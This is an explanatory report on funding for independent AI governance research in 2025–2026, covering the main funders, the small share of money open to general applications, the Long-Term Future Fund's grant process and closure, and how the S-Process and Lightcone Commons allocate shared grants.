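# Funding for independent AI governance research and who can do it full-time

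## Who pays for independent AI governance research

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and practices that societies use, or could use, to steer artificial intelligence, such as laws, technical standards, company policies and agreements between states. Some of this research leads to reports or standards. RAND, an American research institute, wrote the report *Securing Model Weights*, about protecting the files that make up a trained AI model from theft. Algorithm Audit, a small nonprofit, led work on a Dutch technical agreement after a grant let it hire more full-time staff, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*.

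In this report, an independent researcher is someone who does research without being paid a salary for it by a university, think tank, company or government. Such people live on grants, fellowships or savings. Independent research also includes salaried work at nonprofits that answer to no company or government, so a policy analyst at such a nonprofit does independent research without being an independent researcher. The funding sources below support independent research in this wider sense, and only some of them fund people who work alone.

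A grant is money for a stated purpose that the recipient does not pay back. A fellowship is a fixed-term programme that gives selected people a stipend, and usually a mentor, while they do research or train for it. In regranting, a funder gives a chosen person a budget to make grants at their own discretion. A request for proposals, or RFP, is a funder's public call for applications on topics it has chosen. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status. Some foundations will pay an individual only through a fiscal sponsor.

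### Philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risk

Most of the money counted so far comes from donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $409 million across 232 grants in 2025 and at about $1 billion in 2026.

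Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, that its AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025. That is about a third of Manifund's $409 million. The amount for research is smaller, since the same team also funds advocacy, field-building, information security and work to get governments and companies to adopt ideas.

For 2026, only overall totals are available, and the two sources differ. The job advertisement gives around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. A September post, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives over $1 billion for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, not counting biosecurity. That list doesn't name governance, but the total may include some governance funding. One of the post's example grants, $68 million over three years for the data and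 forecasting group Epoch AI, was made partly on the recommendation of Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team.

The other donors in this tradition are smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit with interests in AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The Astralis Foundation, in the UK and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors.

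Some of their calls are entirely for governance research. In autumn 2026 Astralis and Macroscopic offered around $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer, for instance as suppliers of chip-making technology or as neutral parties who check that states keep an agreement. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, and the call closed on 23 October.

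Between such calls, the large funders mostly look for grantees themselves. Coefficient Giving attributes its own limits to staff time. It wrote that each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk teams is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the same teams, says new grantmakers should expect to handle more than $30 million in their first year. This workload puts small applicants at a disadvantage. A grantmaker who gave out $10 million a year entirely in $50,000 grants would have to approve 200 of them, close to one every working day. A single grant to an organisation that does its own hiring takes far less of the grantmaker's time, even if the investigation is much more thorough.

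### Foundations concerned with rights and the public interest

A separate group of foundations came to AI from civil rights, labour, education, journalism and the arts. They worry about what AI does to people now, through discrimination, surveillance, lost work or the power of a few large companies, and they tend to describe the remedy as giving the public more say. In 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Packard and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about what Macroscopic or Astralis plans to give in 2026. But the pledge covers democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and the share that will go to governance research is unknown.

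Little of the coalition's $500 million pledge has passed through its pooled fund so far. The fund's first grants came in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each, $3 million for a civic project led by the research institute Data & Society, and $10 million set aside for an open call. Together these come to less than 4% of the pledge, and the members plan to do much of their giving through their own programmes. Several of the ten recipients do governance research by any definition. The AI Now Institute, for example, received its grant for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government.

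Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) followed in September and offers $75,000 to $1 million for projects led by communities in the United States. A lone policy researcher would have trouble qualifying, because individuals can apply only with a fiscal sponsor or another charity as intermediary, and proposals that are mainly research, with no community leadership or action, are out of scope.

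Europe has a smaller fund of the same kind, the European AI & Society Fund. It has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to public interest organisations in 27 countries, and it recently raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. When it offered renewals to existing grantees, 14 of the 24 that applied received a total of €1.8 million, an average of just under €130,000 each. Its current programme, described in its *Call for proposals*, offers €2 million in grants of up to €150,000, also to organisations. The programme is about how the public thinks and talks about AI, which is fairly different from research on rules.

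The two traditions overlap somewhat. Packard, a founding member of Humanity AI, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI's risks (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). Coefficient Giving says its China specialist would work with the same dialogues. The traditions differ considerably for a person without an employer, though. Several of the catastrophic-risk funders have ways to pay individuals directly, while the public-interest programmes described here pay organisations or individuals backed by one.

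### Governments and AI companies

Public research money is plentiful, but it goes to institutions, and most of it is for building AI or for technical safety. In February 2026 the European Commission opened two calls worth €307.3 million under its Horizon Europe programme. EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026) describes them as funding for AI services, robotics, quantum technology and similar development. In the United States the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which Manifund lists at about $1.5 million per award over one year. Only university-led teams can apply, and the topics are technical, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control.

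The British government's funding comes closer to governance. Its AI Security Institute opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and the topics include the disruption that AI failures could cause in finance, healthcare and energy. Applicants must belong to an academic institution or a nonprofit. According to its *Grants*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. A university can cover wages for the month or two until the money arrives, which someone living on savings may not be able to do.

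AI companies and their foundations are the newest source. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give around $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The foundation does not take applications for that work, and as of 1 November it had not published the list of safety-related grants, worth more than $130 million, that it said in June it was finalising. Its programme for American nonprofits awarded $50 million to 163 of them in October, but that money is for community services, arts and local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable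 Windfall*.

Money from AI companies is awkward for governance research because much of the research is about those companies. Some funders therefore limit their financial ties to them. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in firms that its policy grants might affect. But a grant from a government body can still contain company money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million for technical research.

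Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz are themselves heavily invested in AI. He asks what would happen to safety funding if AI companies crash, and does not allege that the investments give anyone influence. If he is right, a nonprofit can be free of any company's direction and still depend on how well AI companies do.

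### How much of the money is open to applications

For someone with a research idea and no employer, a fund's size matters less than whether it will consider their application. The table gives Manifund's figures for 13 funders. "General applications" here means that people can propose their own projects without waiting for the funder to request proposals on a topic it has chosen.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications |
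|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
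| BlueDot Impact | almost $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

Some of these funders are new. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, runs grant rounds that several donors share. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and started making grants in earnest in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. Manifund, which also publishes the bulletin, is a website where anyone can publicly request funding for a project. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, so the 2025 figure is for the older fund.

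The six funders that take general applications expect to give

64 + 45 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 4 = $142 million

out of a total of $1,852 million. That is 7.7%, or about 8%.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, which does technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). That is more than the six open funders together expect to give that year.

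The same calculation for 2025 gives about $42 million out of $566 million, or 7%. The comparison is loose because two funders have no figure for that year, but it suggests that the money open to applications has more than tripled while its share of the total has hardly changed.

SFF and Lightcone Commons account for $109 million of the $142 million. Both make grants mainly in rounds, and SFF's main 2026 round recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations, so most of this money is not for people working alone. The other four funders expect to give a combined $33 million, under 2% of the overall total.

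The 8% is uncertain because many of its inputs are estimates. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that no longer exists, and the GTR figure is a €50 million promise spread over three to seven years. The least certain large number is the OpenAI Foundation's giving, but if the foundation gave nothing, the share would rise only to 9%. The share is more sensitive to SFF, whose main round came in at more than twice the top of its own estimate of $14–28 million. If that round had stayed at $28 million, the share would be 6%.

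More importantly, all these figures cover AI safety as a whole, and technical work takes much of the money. If the 2025 ratio at Coefficient Giving held across the field, roughly a third would go to governance, but there is no good reason to think it does. SFF and the Transformative AI Fund both support governance work. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety money goes largely to technical research at universities.

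Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sends part of its money through Manifund's platform ($2.8 million in the first ten months of 2026). Counting this money once would change the share by less than one percentage point.

"No" in the last column is also too simple for Coefficient Giving. It has open calls for training programmes, events and similar work that brings people into the field, and in September 2026 it started Project Tailwind, which offers $200,000 or more to people who want to found new AI safety organisations. Its field-building team also takes general applications for work that fits none of its programmes. A governance researcher with plans for an institute might get funding through one of these routes. None of the calls is aimed at a researcher who wants a year's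 salary to write about liability law, and that person probably would not be funded.

The table omits the rights-based foundations. Adding Humanity AI at $100 million a year, and counting none of it as open to general applications, would lower the open share to about 7%.

Only 8% of the money is open to individuals who apply directly, on a topic of their own choosing, without an organisation selecting them first. A good part of the rest reaches individuals indirectly, when a funded organisation hires someone or a fellowship programme pays stipends out of a large grant.

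### How many people work on AI governance full-time

In September 2025, an estimated 489 full-time equivalents worked on AI policy, governance or advocacy at 45 organisations. This total adds up estimates based on each organisation's website, with two people at half time counted as one. A rougher estimate for 2022 was about 100.

The 489 people include many whose work is not independent in either sense: 50 at the European AI Office, 35 at the British and American government institutes, and 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, about 385 remain. Some of these are campaigners or grantmakers, and hardly any are independent researchers in the narrow sense, because the figure was reached by looking for staff.

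The count is too high in some places and too low in others. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was on the governance of very advanced AI. It also leaves out Anthropic, most university departments, and several public-interest groups that Humanity AI funds, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Data & Society. The rights tradition in particular must be larger than the list suggests.

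This method misses almost everyone who works alone on a grant, because they have no organisation to put on the list. It can easily miss fellows too. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That is equivalent to about 18 people working full-time for a year. Google Scholar, where researchers choose their own subject labels, had 45 profiles under "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. A profile shows an interest in the subject, but not whether anyone is paying for the work.

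## Small grants decided as applications arrive

People who work alone have few places to ask for money. Of the six funders that take general applications, four accept them at any time and decide each one as it arrives. The four are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the rolling funder with the longest public record, has closed. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, or about $42,000 each on average. It paid for work on pandemics and other long-term risks as well as AI. Its managers published their scoring method, acceptance rates and long lists of grants, so readers can follow an application through the whole process.

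### From the form to the payment

Applicants filled in a form with a plan and a budget. The managers first rejected clearly unsuitable applications without a full evaluation, a step they called desk rejection. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that were not desk-rejected. These rates imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

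Each remaining application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, wrote an assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could then read the assessment and add their scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a set threshold. Several of the same people later set up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) with the same procedure. Its *Our grantmaking process* lists what they look for: a clear account of how the work would reduce risk, a track record, and a low chance of doing harm. A niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore can still score well, because it might have a large influence if they don't.

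Averaging gives one enthusiastic manager a lot of weight. In one case, a $99,330 grant to a nonprofit that maintains websites for the AI safety field passed the vote because the principal investigator strongly supported it, although two other managers who studied it were not convinced. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fund leaned towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, since the managers expected the few great successes to come from such grants. By 2023, though, each manager had so many applications that most applications had only one full reader, with the chair as a second check, so a lot depended on who that reader was.

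The principal investigator also set the amount. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) describes a common rule of offering about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry. The investigator might adjust a request that was far from that figure, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so applicants who asked for too little would often be underfunded.

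After approval, other reviewers checked matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law. Almost every approved application passed. The applicant then signed a grant agreement and waited for the money. Several grants in the 2023 list had been approved but not yet paid when the list came out.

### Why the same proposal can pass in March and fail in September

A funder that decides on applications as they arrive can't compare them with later ones, so it needs a fixed bar for what to fund. How high to set the bar depends on how much money it has. A funder that runs rounds can instead rank all the applications in a round and fund the best until the money runs out.

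Suppose that C(b) is the total cost of the applications in a typical month that score at least b. A fund with a balance of B, expected donations of D a month and a wish to last T months can spend

B/T + D

each month, so it should choose the bar b at which C(b) equals that sum. When the balance or the donations fall, C(b) has to fall too, and the only way to lower it is to raise b. If more good applications arrive, C(b) goes up at every value of b, and the bar must rise even though the fund is no poorer.

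The crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors in this field, collapsed in November 2022, while applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) kept growing. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. To last six months on the reserve alone, it would have had to cut spending to about $165,000 a month.

According to the Long-Term Future Fund, its managers raised the average score needed for funding from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in the summer of 2023. The threshold peaked around September 2023 and was back at roughly its early-2023 level by the following spring. A proposal with scores of 4.5, 2 and 1.5, which average 2.67, would therefore have passed in March 2023, failed in September and passed again in March 2024.

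Bergal and colleagues calculated that the first increase alone would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. In mid-2023 they also put on hold about 40% of the grants that had passed, starting with the lowest-scoring. The acceptance rate, including desk rejections, fell from 37.4% to 19.3% in the eleven months from May 2023.

To show donors what extra money would buy, two managers sorted six months of real applications by score and blended some of them into fictional examples. With $1 million to spend over six months, the fund might pay $50,000 for a technology policy consultant to advise a new division at an American think tank. With $5 million, it might also pay $2,500 for a legal researcher to spend two weeks on how antitrust law affects cooperation between AI companies on safety. It would need $10 million before it might pay $75,000 for a master's degree in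 conflict and security with a focus on AI. The bar of 2.9 was between the first two levels, so in the summer of 2023 the fund might or might not have paid for the antitrust research.

The managers warned that their scores were precise only near the threshold, and that the applicant's suitability mattered as much as the topic. They said the typical application that a small change in the bar would decide scored just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. It came from a recent graduate of a strong university with some interest in the field, nothing exceptional on their CV, and a research plan that the managers didn't find compelling. If the fund rejected someone like that in 2023, the decision mostly reflected its finances.

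A fund could avoid some of this by saving in good years. The LTFF evened out its spending over months but deliberately not over years, partly because donors had complained about funds that left money unspent.

### What governance researchers received

About 9% of the grants the fund made public for January 2022 to April 2023 (about 25 of roughly 275) were for AI governance or policy, judging by the one-line descriptions in the 2023 list. Most of the others were for technical AI safety. The count is rough because some descriptions are vague and 52 grantees asked not to be listed.

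The table shows a selection, mostly from that list. The second part-time stipend comes from a copy of the fund's database in the Longterm Wiki (2026), and the surveys come from the ARM Fund's list of its managers' earlier grants.

| Work | Amount | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a paper on governing AI through control of computing power | $1,200 | 40 hours | ($30 an hour) |
| A joint paper on access to computing power | $2,500 | 5 months, part-time | $500 |
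| Two projects on AI governance and strategy | $8,673 | 3 months, part-time | $2,891 |
| Trying out social science research on AI governance | $9,000 | 8 months | $1,125 |
| Completing a governance report and an article | $11,560 | 2 months | $5,780 |
| Exploring careers in AI governance | $20,000 | 3 months | $6,667 |
| Independent work on AI governance and strategy | $69,940 | 6 months | $11,657 |
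| Public and expert surveys, at GovAI | $231,608 | 2 years | $9,650 |

The monthly figures vary by a factor of more than 20, and part-time work accounts for only some of the difference. Experience also matters, as does location, because the fund looked at local industry pay. The survey grant may include the cost of running the surveys.

Grants under about $10,000 paid for a limited amount of work. A student or someone with a job could use $2,500 to write a paper on evenings and weekends over five months, but $500 a month doesn't replace a wage where most of these applicants live. Other grants of this size each funded a single defined project. One provided $3,000 to study whether the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to share extreme profits, would hold up internationally, and another provided $5,250 for research on international AI standards.

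A grant of $10,000 to $30,000 could cover two to four months of full-time work, and people often used one to move from one position to the next. One person received $12,000 to live on for two months before joining an American think tank, and another received $26,800 to spend three or four months helping a think tank set up an AI governance division. Such a grant is useful to someone who already has the next job, because anyone else would have to start looking for one almost at once.

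The grant of around $70,000 paid for half a year at a professional rate. A full year at that rate would cost about $140,000, near the upper limit of most small-grant programmes. An organisation quickly costs more than that. In 2021 the LTFF gave $177,000 to turn GovAI from a research centre at Oxford into an independent nonprofit, and another funder added $80,000. The combined $257,000 was for three months of one person's salary, legal and other costs, and pay for the first two employees (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021).

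The fund also occasionally paid people to work less at their jobs. It gave one researcher at Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory $100,000 to make up for lost income when he went half-time to do a PhD related to AI safety. His subject was technical, but the same arrangement could suit a lawyer or civil servant who wants to do governance research and isn't ready to resign.

### What happens when a funder drops its deadlines

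Until 2021 the LTFF ran three rounds a year, with around 50 applications in each. Applicants would wait two months on average just for the next deadline, assuming ideas come up evenly through the year. After the fund switched to rolling applications, the median time from application to answer was 29 days in the period to April 2023. This is a large improvement for someone whose job offer will expire or whose savings are running out.

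Applications rose steeply after the switch. The fund received 211 in 2020, about 18 a month. The monthly average was 35 in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) saw the opposite. It had reason to want fewer proposals. *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (2022) reports that NSF evaluated more than 43,000 of them in the 2021 financial year, with the help of over 33,000 outside reviewers. In 2015 NSF removed the deadlines from four earth science programmes. *How can the National Science Foundation cope*, by the economist Chris Blattman, quotes a news report that proposals dropped by 59%. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, gives the numbers as 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the eleven months after the change. Scaled up to twelve months, the second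 number would be about 357, a fall of about 56%. The effect seems to last more than a year, since a smaller NSF programme that dropped its deadlines in 2011 lost more than half its submissions and they did not come back.

A likely explanation is that a deadline makes people submit proposals that aren't ready, because the alternative is to wait for months. It is much less clear whether the proposals that disappeared were the weak ones. After NSF's biology directorate ended its deadlines in 2018, it also received fewer proposals but still funded about 20% of them, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. If the budget and the size of awards had stayed the same, the success rate should have risen. So either the total budget for awards shrank or the awards got bigger, and neither would show that quality improved. The directorate found that applicants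 had not become less diverse by race, ethnicity, gender or career stage, which had been one of the worries.

The LTFF's applications may have gone up, unlike NSF's, because the field was growing fast, the fund had more money to give, and there were fewer other funders to ask after FTX collapsed. Any of these could hide a fall caused by the lack of a deadline. Also, most people who apply to NSF have a university post and can put a proposal off until next term, while someone who needs a stipend by April has to apply in time to get it.

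There is no sign that open applications brought the LTFF much worse proposals. Excluding desk rejections, it accepted 54% of applications in late 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021) and 50% over the next sixteen months. In that later period it was receiving two or three times as many applications, and it raised its bar partway through. But the people who judged the proposals' quality had also chosen the new system.

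### Delays and closure

The faster system was hard to staff. Most of the LTFF's managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. When applications came in rounds, they could set aside two weeks three times a year to review them. Rolling applications gave each manager separate deadlines throughout the year. The median response time was 29 days, but by 2023 the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because some applicants waited a very long time. The fund changed its application form to warn applicants that it might miss their deadlines and to advise those in a hurry to apply elsewhere too.

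The fund's income was also unsteady. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had provided about 45% of its money in 2022. In 2023 the two agreed to reduce their ties, and Open Philanthropy instead promised two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Donors used up the whole match, and the fund recovered for a while before shrinking sharply. Manifund counts 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. The fund published no detailed report on any period after March 2024, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from lack of money and how much from lack of time.

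The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026. They had other work they thought was more valuable, including Lightcone Commons, which one of them had just founded. They also concluded that running a stream of small grants requires full-time staff, and none of them wanted to do it full-time. Some of the grants they cared about most, to individuals and for work close to policy, were legally complex and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. By then, other funders were making many small grants for AI safety, which had not been true in 2017. The managers asked for the new fund to have a different name because they thought the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people who were leaving.

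The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million or so for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and left the rest to the successor. The closure itself probably changed little for independent governance researchers in 2026, because the fund made 20 grants a year across all its subjects and was already supporting very few of these researchers.

### What is open now

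The successor is the Transformative AI Fund. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and takes applications at any time from individuals and organisations. AI governance is one of its two main subjects. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. A grant can therefore pay for anything from a short project to a year of one person's time.

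The fund started with about $1 million. That would cover around 24 grants at the LTFF's average grant size, two of them for governance if governance got the same 9% share as before. The number should be higher if the fund raises the $4 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026, or if it acts on its stated focus. However, EA Funds is most interested in people who are starting new organisations, because it thinks the field has plenty of training schemes and too few places to employ people. A researcher who just wants to keep writing may find it harder to get funding than they would have from the LTFF.

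Outsiders can't yet check how the fund is doing. It promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and by 1 November it had published neither the report nor any grants, though EA Funds' other funds had no entries for that quarter in their shared database either. The fund says decisions take six to eight weeks, but in November it warned on its form that they were taking longer. Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF after an evaluation in 2023 but has not carried that recommendation over to this fund, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

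BlueDot's Rapid Grants are much quicker and smaller. The application takes about 15 minutes, the decision takes about five days, and the limit is $20,000. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 of these grants, an average of about $3,200 each, according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*. It pays the whole sum at once after some checks, and the grantee sends a short report within 60 days of finishing. At the $30 an hour the LTFF paid for the computing-power paper, $3,200 pays for a little over 100 hours, or not quite three weeks of full-time work. That is enough to finish a draft, go to a conference or test whether an idea is worth pursuing.

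Rapid Grants make up 92% of the grants in BlueDot's four programmes but only 36% of the money. These figures cover biosecurity as well as AI safety. Larger sums go through its Career Transition Grants and Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects and organisations. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but people who have, or who are already active in the field, are more likely to get a Rapid Grant.

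On Manifund, any regrantor can fund part or all of a posted proposal from their own budget, without a committee scoring it. Most regrantors work in AI safety, and their reasons usually appear next to the grant. Only one regrantor needs to be convinced, and payment can follow within days. The disadvantage is that proposals are public, so anyone can see when one gets no response.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the programme has paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects since 2023. Regrantors made 146 of those grants between April 2025 and June 2026. Half of these 146 were for less than about $7,000, while ten grants of $50,000 or more, to organisations, a film and a blogging fellowship, made up more than 40% of the money. The biggest recipient was Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle very advanced AI, with $365,000 from five regrantors.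 The largest contributor of the five, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, wrote "I asked Forethought to apply", so some of the largest grants begin with an invitation even though the website is open.

The grants with "governance" in their titles were small: $12,000 to start an exchange on AI governance with a focus on China, $5,000 for a project called *Precautionary AGI Governance*, and about $1,000 towards presenting a poster at a workshop. A few regrantors paid $32,000 to $40,000 for several months of one person's time, but those grants were for technical work or general career support.

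Two newer options might suit a governance researcher who needs more. The Falcon Fund, which one of the regrantors runs on Manifund's site, has $500,000 to give, mainly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide within a week. By late September it had made five grants. The GTR AI Safety Fund asks for a proposal of one to three pages and a CV, and tries to give a first answer within 21 days. Its listed topics include international agreements and their verification, and it accepts individuals at any career stage, but it doesn't publish its grant sizes.

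## Rounds in which several donors share the cost of grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons, which account for about three quarters of the money open to general applications, both run their rounds with versions of the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"). Evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, read the applications and say what they would fund, and software combines their opinions into one list of grants. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the donors agree on four to twelve evaluators for each round and keep the final say over every grant.

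### From opinions to a list of grants

An evaluator in the S-Process gives each project a marginal value function, which states how much the next dollar would be worth given what the project has already received. The simplest version is a straight line:

m(x) = v × (1 − x/L)

Here x is the money the project has so far, v is the value of its first dollar, and L is the amount beyond which more money would be useless. Only comparisons within one evaluator's list matter, so an evaluator can't gain influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten.

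The software allocates the budget in small steps. At each step, the donor's money goes to the evaluator the donor most wants to trust with the next dollar, and then to the project that evaluator values most at that moment. Donors express this trust with functions too, one per evaluator, which fall as more money passes through that person. The evaluators then discuss their disagreements, change their numbers and run the simulation again. They vote on which topics to discuss, and their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

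Suppose a donor has $120,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. Three projects have applied: a policy institute, a legal researcher who wants $75,000 for a year's work, and a training course. Ana values the first dollar at 10 for the institute, 7.5 for the researcher and 0 for the course. Ben's values are 8.5, 0 and 7. Every $10,000 that a project receives, from either of them, lowers its value by 1. Ana and Ben take turns giving out $10,000 at a time. The numbers in brackets are the values at the time.

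| Turn | Ana funds | Ben funds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institute (10) | Institute (7.5) |
| 2 | Institute (8) | Course (7) |
| 3 | Researcher (7.5) | Course (6) |
| 4 | Institute (7) | Course (5) |
| 5 | Researcher (6.5) | Institute (4.5) |
| 6 | Researcher (5.5) | Course (4) |

The institute ends up with $50,000, the course with $40,000 and the researcher with $30,000. Ben thinks the researcher's project is worthless, but this doesn't reduce the researcher's grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which averaged its managers' scores, a zero from Ben would have lowered the application's average.

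Ben helps the researcher by accident. If he had cared only about the course, Ana would have had to give the institute $40,000 of her $60,000, leaving $20,000 for the researcher. The donor's opinion of Ana matters even more. If the donor had trusted only her, the researcher would have received $50,000 and the course nothing. Applicants can't control what Ben cares about or whom the donor trusts.

A project can get a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with the support of only one group of evaluators. In 2025, SFF had twelve evaluators in three tracks: a main track with six people, and freedom and fairness tracks with three each. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by track, and 30 of the 88 grants drew all their money from a single track. Among governance organisations, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance got its whole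 $400,000 from the main track, and The Future Society got its whole $336,000 from the freedom track.

SFF also restores some averaging by adding a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose functions are the average of the other evaluators'. It directed about 10% of the money in 2025 and, by Manifund's figures, about 16% in 2026.

A falling function suits grants to organisations better than salaries for people who work alone. An institute can do something useful with almost any sum. The legal researcher in the example asked for a year's funding and got less than five months', which may not be enough to leave a job for. The first $30,000 could therefore be worth less than the next $30,000, and a function that only falls can't represent that. Donors can adjust the final amounts by hand, and SFF's grants to named individuals have been large (over $200,000 each in 2025), so the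 problem probably matters more in rounds with smaller grants.

The functions are still useful after the money runs out. In its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, SFF reran the simulation with an extra $5 million to show other donors which applicants would have received the additional money.

### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, the founder of Lightcone Commons, helped develop the S-Process and runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong. For the new platform, he kept the core of the method but made it easier for several donors to use at once. Each evaluator enters an order for funding projects. For example, an evaluator might fund Alpha until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar to Beta, then fund both until another dollar to either is only as good as a dollar to Gamma, and continue down the list this way. Donors enter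 the same kind of order, but they can include evaluators as well as projects.

When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor is willing to fund a project up to $100,000 and has a budget of $8 million, and another is willing to go to $150,000 and has $2 million. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the rest alone:

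First donor: $100,000 × 8/10 = $80,000

Second donor: $100,000 × 2/10 + $50,000 = $70,000

If the budgets were swapped, the first donor would pay $20,000 and the second $130,000, and the project would still get $150,000. Evaluators who like the same project split its cost by the same rule, using the budgets that donors have routed through them.

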